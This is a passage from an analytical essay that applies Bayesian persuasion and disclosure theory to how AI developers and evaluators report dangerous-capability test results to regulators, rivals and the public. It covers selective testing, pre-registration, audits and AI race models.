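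They prove that upper censorship is optimal for any distribution of states if the probability density of the threshold is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. Bell curves and flat distributions both meet this condition. The result extends to an evaluator that shares the public's priorities and faces a regulator that is too lenient by an unknown amount. If the evaluator is fairly sure of the threshold, it should set the cutoff so that the group's average severity is slightly above the likely threshold. Raising the average further excludes more models from the group and makes the regulator almost no more likely to act on the rest. If the average falls below the likely threshold, the regulator will more often than not fail to act on any model in the group. An earlier version of the paper, by the same three economists (2019), adds that the sender should pool more when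 it is more certain of the receiver's preferences. By that reasoning, an evaluator should reveal more when the regulator is new or has new leadership.

Very small errors about the regulator's priorities rarely matter. Example C depends on a tie at exactly 8, but leaving one moderate model out of the group raises its average to 8.1 and lowers the public's gain only from 2.00 to 1.99. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that such a small adjustment is almost always available. One exception is a job candidate who hopes for a long-term contract from a recruiter who is nearly indifferent between that and a short-term one. The candidate's expected payoff can fall from 0.5 to below 0.1, however small the uncertainty. Their result concerns vanishingly small uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to an evaluator whose guesses range from 4 to 20.

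Knowing the average threshold doesn't help much either. In *Persuasion with ambiguous receiver preferences*, Sapiro-Gheiler (2023) considers a sender who knows only the mean and bounds of the receiver's threshold and plans for the least favourable distribution that fits them. Suppose the evaluator in Example C knows that the threshold lies between 4 and 20 and averages 6. There could still be an even chance that it is just above 8, so pooling all the moderate models guarantees a gain of only 1.0. The guaranteed gain would exceed 1.7 only if the average were below 4.6.

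The evaluator gains nothing by asking the regulator for its threshold and tailoring the report to the answer when three conditions hold: the regulator has two actions, both sides' payoffs are linear in the state, and the threshold is independent of the state. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) show this in a later version of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*. The regulator will name whichever threshold gets it the most useful report, so the evaluator has to design its reports to make an honest answer worthwhile. Once it does, a single public rule can achieve the same outcome. With more than two actions, this equivalence breaks down and asking may help.

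### When the regulator has evidence of its own

A regulator may run its own tests, read incident reports or hear from a second evaluator. Suppose the evaluator in Example C pools all 40 models, unaware that the regulator has a test that flags 80% of severe models and 20% of moderate ones. The test flags 14 of the 40, and the regulator restricts them because their expected harm is about 13 each. The other 26 have an expected harm of about 5 each, so the regulator releases them, including two severe models. The public gains 1.42, less than under full disclosure.

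A weaker test hurts the public even more. If it flags 55% of severe models and 45% of moderate ones, which is barely better than chance, the unflagged models have an expected harm of 7.4. That is just below the threshold, so the regulator releases 21 models, of which four or five are severe, and the public's gain falls to 1.07. In both cases, the extra information makes the regulator better off by its own priorities, but the public loses because the information undoes the pooling without identifying all the severe models.

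An evaluator that knows about the test can adjust by pooling fewer moderate models. With the weak test, it could pool 24 instead of 30, so that even an unflagged model has an expected harm above 8, and the public would gain 1.94. With the stronger test, it could pool only seven, and the public would gain 1.77. Gradwohl and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Hu and Weng and by Matysková and Montes, which show more generally that as the receiver's private information becomes less informative, the best policy does almost as well as if the receiver had none. *Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) shows that payoffs needn't rise or fall steadily as that information becomes more precise.

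*Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) explains that a pooled report has its intended effect only if every reader who might receive it agrees on the average severity of the group. Readers will agree if their own information places the model in a band of severity but reveals nothing about where in the band it lies. A regulator with any other kind of evidence will form its own estimate of the average, which the evaluator cannot see.

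The best policy can also change form. *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) gives the example of a platform promoting a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A customer benefits from buying if the quality is above 3/4. If the customer has no other information, the platform's best policy is to reveal only whether the quality is above 1/2. Quality in the upper half averages exactly 3/4, so the customer buys, just as the regulator in Example C restricts a group that averages exactly 8.

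If the customer has private evidence, the platform does better with a different rule. It strongly recommends products of quality around 3/4, which persuades even doubtful customers to buy them. It gives the very good and the fairly poor products the same vaguer report, and only customers with encouraging private evidence buy those. The platform can be vague about its best products because most customers will already have encouraging evidence about them.

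An evaluator that always wanted restriction could copy this rule. It would issue its clearest warnings about models near the regulator's threshold and a vague warning about the most dangerous ones, relying on the regulator to notice those by itself. In Guo and Shmaya's basic model, the sender loses the same amount whenever the receiver says no. But the public in Example C loses 17 times as much from the release of a severe model as from the release of a moderate one, so an evaluator acting for the public should be most reluctant to be vague about the most dangerous models.

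An evaluator could learn what the regulator knows by watching its decisions. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, design an algorithm for this. The sender tries different reports, records how often the receiver takes each action in each state, and infers the receiver's outside source of information from the points at which the receiver's behaviour jumps. Over T rounds, the sender's total shortfall compared with a fully informed sender grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4). Under that guarantee, halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds.

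The algorithm needs an outside source that never changes, a receiver whose priorities the sender already knows, and many decisions. Regulators of frontier models will make few decisions before their methods, staff or legal powers change. The algorithm also experiments by sending reports that may lead the regulator to release a severe model, to see whether it does. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities cannot accept that risk the way a platform can accept mistakes while learning about its customers. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which the sender uses past decisions to narrow down what the receiver might believe, then plans for the worst of the remaining possibilities.

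### Planning for the worst case

Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, propose a method for a sender who doesn't know what else the receiver will learn. The sender first works out how each policy would perform if the additional information were as harmful to the sender as possible, and keeps only the policies that do best in that worst case. From these, the sender picks the one that does best if its original beliefs turn out to be right.

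An example with a prosecutor and a judge illustrates the method. The defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a minor crime with probability 1/4 and guilty of a serious one with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3 and gives longer sentences when a serious crime is more likely. Under standard persuasion theory, the prosecutor should group half of the innocent defendants with all the guilty ones, which makes the probability of guilt in the group exactly 2/3. But if a witness then identifies even a few of the serious criminals, the probability for everyone else in the group drops below 2/3 and the judge acquits them.

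The robust policy is to reveal innocence but keep the two crimes pooled. The judge will convict a defendant guilty of either crime, and a witness who reveals which crime was committed can only return the sentence to what it would have been under full disclosure. Planning for the worst therefore rules out pooling states when the receiver could hold some belief about them that would leave the sender worse off than revealing them, and allows it otherwise.

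Moderate and severe models fail this test. If the regulator believes that a model is probably moderate but has a small chance of being severe, it releases the model, whereas full disclosure would let it catch the severe ones. Suppose that an incident exposes one of the 10 severe models. The other 39 models in the group then have an expected harm of 7.7, and the regulator releases all of them. The public gains 0.17 instead of 2.0. Pooling all the moderate models with the severe ones therefore guarantees almost nothing, while pooling half of them guarantees 0.85 and full disclosure guarantees 1.7. Harmless and moderate models can share a report without lowering the guarantee, because this regulator releases both anyway, so two labels, "severe" and "not severe", would be enough.

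A fully informed person who disclosed everything would do less damage than that single incident. If every developer of a moderate model proved it was moderate, the regulator would release those models and restrict the severe ones, so the public would gain 1.7, as under full disclosure. The danger comes from partial information that identifies a few severe models and makes the rest look safer.

Few evaluators will assume that the worst always happens, so Dworczak and Pavan also consider a sender who weighs the worst case against the expected one. In Example C, full disclosure is better if the worst case gets a weight above 15%, and pooling all the moderate models is better below that. Partial pooling never beats both, because each extra moderate model in the group raises the expected gain by a fixed amount and lowers the guarantee by a fixed amount.

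Problems can also arise if the evaluator's staff don't apply the rule as designed. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) includes this risk and has the sender judge each policy by the worst version it might end up carrying out.

### Readers who misread the rule

So far the regulator has understood exactly what each label means. Guo and Spiess prove that a policy designed for sophisticated readers, who account for how the sender chooses what to reveal, can do arbitrarily worse with naive readers than the best policy designed for them. Policies for sophisticated readers also tend to be complicated and hard to compute, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, who need only the revealed facts.

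By that standard, complete pooling is a good design. If the evaluator reports "moderate or severe" for all 40 models, a regulator can take the words literally and still arrive at the correct average of 8. With partial pooling, where only 15 moderate models are in the group, the true average is 10.4, but a regulator that reads the label literally and ignores the random selection will still think it is 8. If its threshold is 10, it will release the whole group, including every severe model. Pooling fewer models therefore provides the margin for error the evaluator wanted only if the regulator knows the selection rule and uses it.

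If the evaluator measures severity on a finer scale, it can avoid this problem by pooling the worst moderate models instead of a random half. A report of "expected harm above 4.5", for example, means the same thing to both kinds of reader. This is another practical reason to prefer upper censorship to random labelling.

### Whether an evaluator should steer an accountable regulator

An evaluator that pools results to change a regulator's decisions substitutes its own priorities for those of a public authority. The regulator answers to ministers, legislators and courts for how it weighs harm against lost benefits, while the evaluator may be an unelected private company or charity. If the regulator has considered the matter and put the loss from restriction at 8, the evaluator's estimate of 3 is one opinion among others.

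The evaluator may also misjudge the cost of restriction. Pooling all the moderate models serves the public better than full disclosure only if restriction costs less than 4, the harm that a moderate model causes. If the true cost is 5, pooling yields a public gain of 1.2 and full disclosure yields 1.5. So the evaluator has to be right about the public's interests as well as the regulator's threshold, and pooling would hide the evidence of a mistake.

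A regulator also cannot tell from the disclosure rule whether the evaluator is considering the public's welfare or ignoring it. An evaluator like the one in Example A, which wants every model restricted whatever the facts, would choose the same rule in Example C, because combining the 30 moderate models with the 10 severe ones leaves no room below the regulator's threshold for harmless models. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* applies the same mathematics to a government that cares partly about its citizens' welfare and closes the media outlets most critical of it.

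A defender of pooling can reply that authorities and customers routinely rely on coarse reports. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *A Delegation Approach to Persuasion*, list credit ratings, restaurant hygiene certificates and the conversion of exam marks into letter grades. These schemes always give the same result the same grade and never give a better result a worse grade, and the same is true of complete pooling in Example C. If the evaluator announces in advance that "dangerous" covers 4 or more units of harm, it deceives nobody, and the regulator can still release a model with that label.

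The reply works better against the charge of deception than against the charge of taking over the regulator's job. A familiar kind of report doesn't necessarily serve the reader. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, shows how pass/fail tests can arise from the sender's interests alone. A sender can hide a bad result by pretending that the test produced no usable evidence. If tests really do fail this way often enough, the sender's best choice is a test that reveals only whether quality is above some threshold. The reply also doesn't cover random pooling, which gives different reports to models with identical results. A developer whose model received the less favorable report would have a fair complaint.

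Who sets the cutoff matters more than how coarse the report is. If a legislature or the regulator decides that "dangerous" begins at 4 units, the evaluator carries out a public decision. But if the evaluator picks the cutoff because it knows the regulator would otherwise release moderate models, it is steering the regulator's decision. Announcing the cutoff openly makes this visible but doesn't give the evaluator the authority to do it.

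### Why a regulator would agree to learn less

In Example C, pooling the results leaves the regulator worse off by its own priorities, consistent with Blackwell's result. Learning the true levels of the 40 models labeled "dangerous" is worth an average of 3 units per model to the regulator. If demanding the raw results costs less than that, the regulator will demand them, and the public's gain will return to 1.7.

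A regulator might still agree to pooling if it expected its own judgement to get worse. Suppose its current leaders agree with the public that restriction causes a loss of 3, but fear that companies or ministers will later pressure the agency into acting as if the loss were 8. They would value a pass/fail system at 2.0 and full disclosure at 1.7, so they would keep the details from their successors. A legislature that distrusted the agency might make the same choice.

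But both could solve this more simply by writing the threshold into the rules and requiring the agency to restrict any model with an expected harm above 3. With full disclosure, this rule would produce the same gain of 2.0, and it would keep working if an incident exposed one severe model or if the agency ran its own tests. Pooling is useful only where nobody can bind the agency directly but somebody can limit what it sees. Even then, the agency would have a reason to ask for the details each time it received the label "dangerous", and the evaluator would have to keep refusing.

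## What happens when the evaluator is not bound to its policy

A policy that withholds part of the signal works only if the evaluator keeps to it after seeing the result. In Example B, the developer's policy is to pass all 40 safe models in every 100 and 10 of the 60 dangerous ones, and the regulator approves all 50 that pass. But once a test has shown a model to be dangerous, the developer would still rather pass it. If the regulator can't check whether the developer followed the policy, nothing stops the developer from passing all 100. The regulator can foresee this, so it ignores the passes, falls back on its prior of 0.6 that a model is dangerous, and approves nothing.

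Random rules are especially easy to abuse. The developer is supposed to pass one dangerous model in six, but if it dislikes the draw, it can draw again without anyone noticing. The cautious evaluator in Example A is tempted to do the opposite and label as "dangerous" the 40 safe models it had promised to pass.

### Why silence can give a bad result away

Developers can often hide a test result but not fake it, because a regulator could ask for the transcripts or repeat the test. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows how this changes the outcome, using the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it but can't lie. If he says the box contains at least six, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven"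 and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. The seller with the best news reveals it, which makes silence look worse, so the seller with the next-best news reveals it too, and so on down to the worst. In Example B, every developer with a safe model would publish the result, and the regulator would treat silence as proof of danger. The developer would get 40 approvals instead of 50, and the regulator's loss would fall from 40 to zero. So a regulator that can verify results is better off when the developer can't commit to a withholding policy.

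Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for what he calls persuasion games, such as a regulated firm choosing which data to show its regulator. He also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data. The seller then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator could read a system card with the same scepticism, since no developer can print every transcript. This inference works only if the buyer knows how many items the seller has. Milgrom suggested that others study the case where nobody can verify that number.

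An evaluator with the public's priorities is less tempted to break its promise, but the pooling can still unravel. In Example C, the evaluator wants the regulator to restrict moderate and severe models, and the report "moderate or severe" achieves this whichever it has found. It also loses nothing by naming the severe ones, and it will name them if it has any doubt that the regulator will act on the vaguer report, because the public loses 17 units when a severe model is released. The regulator will then realise that "moderate or severe" means moderate, and release the moderate models.

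### When the developer may have nothing to report

Unravelling requires the regulator to know that a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about facts that rivals couldn't use against them. One of his answers is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

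In Example D, the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 0.15, and the regulator approves a model if the posterior is 0.2 or less, so without any test results it would approve every model. A share r of developers has run a perfect test, and the regulator doesn't know which ones. Developers with a clean result publish it, perhaps because customers like to see it, while those with a bad result say nothing. The silent group then contains all the dangerous models and the untested safe ones, so the probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous is 0.15/(1 − 0.85r).

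| Share of developers that have tested | Silent developers per 100 | Chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous | Regulator's response to silence | Models approved despite a known bad result, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5 | 16% | approve | 1.5 |
| 20% | 83 | 18% | approve | 3 |
| 5/17 (about 29%) | 75 | 20% | approve | 4.4 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 26% | restrict | 0 |
| 100% | 15 | 100% | restrict | 0 |

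Bad results can stay hidden only while r, the share of developers that have tested, is at most 5/17. Above that share, silence leads to restriction, even for developers whose untested models are safe. When half of developers have tested, about 42 of every 57 silent developers have safe, untested models.

Which row applies to frontier AI depends on how specific the question is. The leading developers all say they test for biological risk, so a system card with no biology results would look bad. Far fewer readers know whether a developer also retrained a model to bring out its biological skills or gave it specialist software, so a bad result from one of these less common tests is easier to hide. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, note that model reports often omit basic details of the test methods.

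The regulator can solve this problem without seeing the results. A register showing which developers have run which tests would be enough, because the regulator could infer that any result a listed developer withheld was bad. The regulator could also refuse to approve any model without a test result, if the law allowed it.

Later events sometimes lead a party to reveal that it withheld information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors who learn bad news from another source may fear something worse than the truth. A manager who then releases a less alarming figure reveals that he had been withholding it. A developer might do the same after outside researchers publish a frightening finding about its model.

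### A public test followed by secret ones

A developer may keep its promise about one test and then run others. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study this kind of partial commitment, with drug companies in mind. Their game runs as follows:

1. The sender publicly chooses a first test, and everyone sees the result.
2. The sender privately learns how many more tests it can run.
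3. It runs as many of these as it likes, one after another, in secret.
4. It publishes whichever of the extra results it chooses, but can't fake any.
5. The receiver acts.

Their main example has three actions, which could stand for blocking a model, releasing it only to vetted customers, and releasing it to everyone. The developer values these at 0, 2 and 3. The regulator allows limited release if the model has at least a one-third chance of being safe, and general release if that chance is at least two-thirds.

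Suppose 25 of every 100 models are safe. Under full disclosure, the developer gets general release for those 25, worth 75 in total. With commitment, it does better by using a first test that all 25 safe models and 50 of the 75 dangerous ones pass. Exactly a third of the 75 models that pass are safe, so all of them get limited release, worth 150 in total.

Now suppose that half of developers can secretly run a second test that reveals whether their model is safe. If it is, the developer publishes the result and moves up to general release. If not, it hides the result and hopes to keep its limited release. But the regulator expects this. Of the 75 models that passed the first test, 12.5 come with proof of safety. The other 62.5 include only 12.5 safe ones, or 20%, so the regulator blocks them all. Developers that never ran a second test also lose their limited release, because the regulator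 can't tell them from those that ran one and hid the result.

The developer can adapt its first test to this suspicion but can't fully recover the loss. With these numbers, a formula from Dai and colleagues gives a best attainable payoff of about 131 instead of 150. The developer therefore loses a quarter of the advantage that withholding had over full disclosure. With other payoffs and thresholds, it can lose almost all of it.

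Dai and colleagues find that the sender cannot get its full commitment payoff when two conditions both hold. The receiver must be uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender's ideal first test must sometimes leave the receiver with a belief that the sender could shift in its own favor by revealing the truth. They call such a belief *non-credible*. In the example, the belief that the model has a one-third chance of being safe is non-credible, because a developer with a safe model would gain by proving that it is safe.

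Uncertainty about how many tests a developer can run matters because a developer with a known capacity can prove that it has hidden nothing. If everyone knows that it can run exactly three more tests, it can run three uninformative ones and publish them all. If the regulator is almost sure of the number, the developer can still get close to its commitment payoff. It falls short when many different capacities are all reasonably likely, because a developer with one more test than another can copy the other's behaviour and use the spare test to look for a favourable result. If the commitment outcome held, this advantage would accumulate with each extra test until the developers with the most tests earned more than general release is worth, which is impossible.

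Example B fails the second condition, so secret tests need not hurt the developer there. A model that passes the first test already has the only approval available, and every model that fails is dangerous, so no further honest result could get it approved. Dai and colleagues make the same point about the prosecutor. A developer that hopes to gain by withholding is therefore more exposed to suspicion when the regulator can choose among graded measures, because a developer with partial approval still has more to gain.

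Even where the commitment outcome can survive, there is always another equilibrium if there is no upper limit on how many tests a sender might be able to run. In that equilibrium, the sender reveals everything in the first test because the receiver assumes the worst about anything the evidence leaves open. This is the best possible outcome for a regulator, but the theory doesn't predict which of the two will occur.

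### Repeating a test until the model passes

It is particularly hard to know how many secret tests an AI developer can run. The developer can rerun an evaluation with new prompts, different tools or a slightly different version of the model, and outsiders can't see how much computing time it spends on this. It can also pick the result it likes best without altering any numbers.

Repeating a test and reporting only a clear result can quickly weaken the evidence. The imperfect test from the first hypothetical flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. With a prior of 0.3, a clear result from a single run leaves a 9% chance that the model is dangerous. If every developer instead runs the test three times and reports a clear result if it gets one, and the runs are independent, 49% of dangerous models and almost every safe model will produce at least one clear result. The chance of danger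 after a clear report rises to about 17.3%, just above the one-in-six threshold of a regulator with the public's priorities. A regulator that knew about the extra runs would restrict every model. One that took the reports at face value would release about 15 dangerous models in every 100 tested. The public's loss would then be about 147, compared with 74 if developers ran the test once and 140 if there were no test.

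Real runs on the same model are not fully independent, so three of them would usually do less damage than this. But developers can make the runs more varied by changing the method, which has a large effect on measured capability.

This has already happened with ordinary performance rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They recommended banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but they also showed by experiment and simulation that choosing the best of several versions raises the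 score.

Companies want high scores on that leaderboard and low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, so the same freedom would let them understate danger. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such practices could spread to safety testing. They also cite reports that give results only for models with the safeguards switched on. Under their standard, developers should report the exact version they tested, the number of runs, and both the average and the highest score. The highest score matters because a single success can prove a capability, but if the test can raise false alarms, readers also need the number of runs to interpret that score. With five independent runs, the hypothetical test would flag 41% of safe models at least once.

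### When the commitment outcome survives

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Arieli and Stewart remove even the public first test. All testing is private, the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender can run, and the sender chooses which results to show. They prove that the sender can still achieve its full commitment payoff in some equilibrium if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a way to punish unexpected reports. The punishment condition holds for a developer that always wants approval, because the regulator can punish it by restricting its model.

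In Example B, suppose that half of developers can run one test and half can run two. The developer needs one in six dangerous models to end up with a pass. It can design a test that every safe model passes and that a dangerous model passes 11.6% of the time, run it as often as it can, and show a pass if it gets one. Among developers with one test, 11.6% of dangerous models get a pass. Among those with two, about 21.8% do, which brings the average to one in six. If a pass always came from a single test, it would imply a 15% chance that the model is dangerous. The regulator allows for the hidden repeats, so it puts the chance at exactly 20% and approves. Each test has to be stricter than under commitment because the developer can choose which result to show.

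For this to work, the regulator must recognise the test it expects to see, know how likely each number of repeats is, and restrict the model if the developer submits anything else. Arieli and Stewart's main result even allows the regulator to reject unexpected evidence that proves a model safe, though a real agency that did this could expect to lose in court.

Arieli and Stewart need a stricter condition if the receiver has to accept conclusive evidence. When the sender wants the same action in every state, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement that no belief be non-credible. The two papers therefore agree that the commitment outcome can survive in Example B. They differ on the case with limited and general release, mainly over what the regulator may believe after a surprise.

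Even a small chance that some developers can't test prevents the exact commitment outcome in Example B. Those developers can only stay silent, and the regulator has to restrict silent developers because otherwise everyone with a bad result would stay silent too. As a result, some safe models aren't approved, whereas the developer's ideal policy gets every safe model approved. In Dye's setting, the possibility of having no result protects a developer with bad news, but here it reduces approvals because the regulator starts out expecting most models to be dangerous.

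### What could bind an evaluator

Pre-registration is the closest practical equivalent to the public first test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to register their methods and decision criteria publicly before a run and to document any changes. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state what results would have overturned their conclusions, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance. Registration makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the score, but it doesn't cover tests that nobody registers, which is the gap that Dai and colleagues analyse. A developer could also try several tests in private and then register the one that makes its model look safest. Dai and colleagues' game leaves out this possibility, since all the secret tests come after the public one.

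A published reporting rule, such as Anthropic's numerical thresholds for some of its biology tests, binds a developer only until the developer changes it. A rule that required advance notice of any change, and kept the old version in force for models already in testing, would bind more tightly. Even then, if the rule assigned labels at random, outsiders couldn't confirm that the developer had followed it unless someone else made the draw.

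Outside custody removes the results from the developer's control. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes doing this with secure hardware that isolates a computation and encrypts its memory. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the test, and the system sends a cryptographically signed result to a public registry. Neither side has to reveal its model or test to the other. The signed result can prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the developer ran no other tests elsewhere or that the test was hard enough to reveal what the model can do.

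Hazardous detail also gives developers a respectable reason to omit information, a problem that a human custodian can address. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such details to an independent body, which then adds its own statement to the public report. An evaluator with the right to say that a developer has redacted material, as METR had in its review of Anthropic, at least stops readers from mistaking a gap for a lack of evidence. But a custodian that depends on the developer for access may be reluctant to use that right.

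An audit checks afterwards whether the evaluator kept its promise. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) sketches a simulation in which a company promises a future level of spending on safety, and a regulator later checks and penalises any shortfall. The company may promise too much if it expects to get away with it. The same applies to disclosure. If auditors examine one release in ten and catch every breach in those they examine, the penalty must exceed the value of ten approvals to deter a developer that gains one approval by cheating. Auditors also have to find the records, and a developer can run tests on computers they don't know about. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain if a developer's published claims have to match its usage policy and licence. That would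 expose contradictions between the documents, but not a result left out of all three.

Reputation can replace formal commitment if the same parties deal with each other often enough. Arieli and Stewart cite two papers in which it restores the commitment payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions. In Example B, a developer that wrongly passes a dangerous model gains one approval. If the regulator catches it and insists on full proof from then on, the developer gets 40 approvals per 100 models instead of 50, a loss of a tenth of an approval per future model. Even if the regulator always catches it, the developer has to care about at least ten future models before honesty is the better choice. Bank supervisors publish results on many banks every year, so they have more opportunity to build this kind of trust.

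Catching a developer that breaks its policy is also harder when the policy is to withhold. Under the policy in Example B, one approved model in five is dangerous anyway, so a single incident doesn't prove a breach. The regulator would need a long record to show that the true rate was higher. If the developer had promised full disclosure and its test were perfect, a single dangerous approved model would prove a breach. A promise to disclose everything is therefore easier to enforce than a promise to withhold a precise amount, and the case for full disclosure gets stronger as the available commitment gets weaker.

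Legal duties can add penalties that a developer can't waive, but somebody has to enforce them. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 drug trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US authorities in 2018 and 2019, in which only 40.9% of the trials met the one-year deadline. Reporting duties are also easier to define for drugs than for AI, because a clinical trial is a recognisable event with patients and a start date. An AI developer can run an informal test in an afternoon, so a law that requires it to report "all evaluations" has to distinguish evaluating a model from trying it out.

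*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. It proposes that regulation require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and justify each one to outside experts. A developer that couldn't do this would have to stop development, so one that kept quiet about its methods would fail by default. But the experts still wouldn't learn of a bad result that the developer kept secret if the methods and results it did submit were convincing on their own.

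## Why rivals, attackers and the public may be told less than the regulator

The analysis so far has assumed that only the regulator sees the evaluation results. Whether to withhold a result from the regulator is a separate question from whether to withhold it from everyone else, but people often confuse the two. A developer may say it can't disclose a result because terrorists or competitors would learn from it, which is a reason to leave the result out of a public report but justifies keeping it from the regulator only to the extent that the regulator might leak it.

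Blackwell showed that a rational decision-maker acting alone can't lose on average by learning more. That guarantee doesn't extend to a public report, because attackers and competitors respond to the same information. Publishing more can therefore leave the public worse off, even if every reader reasons perfectly.

### What a published result gives away

Shevlane and colleagues set out the main hazards of disclosure in 2023. A result can be dangerous even without technical detail, because it shows that something can be done. They compare this to the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, when knowing that one could be built was reputedly worth more than any other secret about it. News that a model can help design a new kind of weapon might likewise persuade a government to start a weapons programme. Releasing test questions carries a different risk, because anyone could train a model on them and so improve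 its dangerous skills.

Publishing a result before release also alerts competitors to a coming product, and they may rush out their own. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, so a competitor may work out that it is behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain thresholds, set high enough to hide the details, and wait until deployment to share more. This pools the results that competitors see, but the regulator can still have them in full.

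### What race models find about information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of what happens when competitors learn about each other. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

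The danger depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, two teams that choose the same safety level are equally likely to win. Cutting safety a little improves a team's odds but makes a win more dangerous, and when capabilities are high, the improvement is too small to be worth it. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams choose high safety and weak teams take more risk, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak.

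If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead and enmity is 1. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.25 below the leader's. It will do so whenever that leaves it any chance of success, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster.

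The formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| Enmity and highest possible capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, capability up to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Publishing evaluation results moves a race from the third column to the fourth, while a confidential report to a regulator leaves it in the third. Publication worsens the outcome in the first two rows and improves it in the last, where cutting corners matters more than skill and the teams care less about losing.

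Developers still have reason to test their own AI systems, even though the second column looks safest. The formal model assumes that any team can adjust its level of safety without knowing anything, but a real developer needs test results to find out which safeguards its system requires.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, using a number called decisiveness to set how much a lead in score improves the odds of winning. They find that ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, where capabilities run from 0 to 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, which gives a lead of 0.25 about an 82%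 chance of winning. A fairly modest lead therefore has to be close to conclusive before secrecy becomes the safer choice.

Openness makes teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they discover they are close. The paper includes historical examples of both effects, though they were chosen to match the theory and so can't confirm it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. An accurate public count would have shown a wide American lead, which in the model calms a race. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched within four months.

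There is little evidence from people playing such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. This fits the worry that Shevlane and colleagues raised. However, the preregistered effects didn't appear, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Participants learned what their opponents had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding a rival's progress would have made them more careful.

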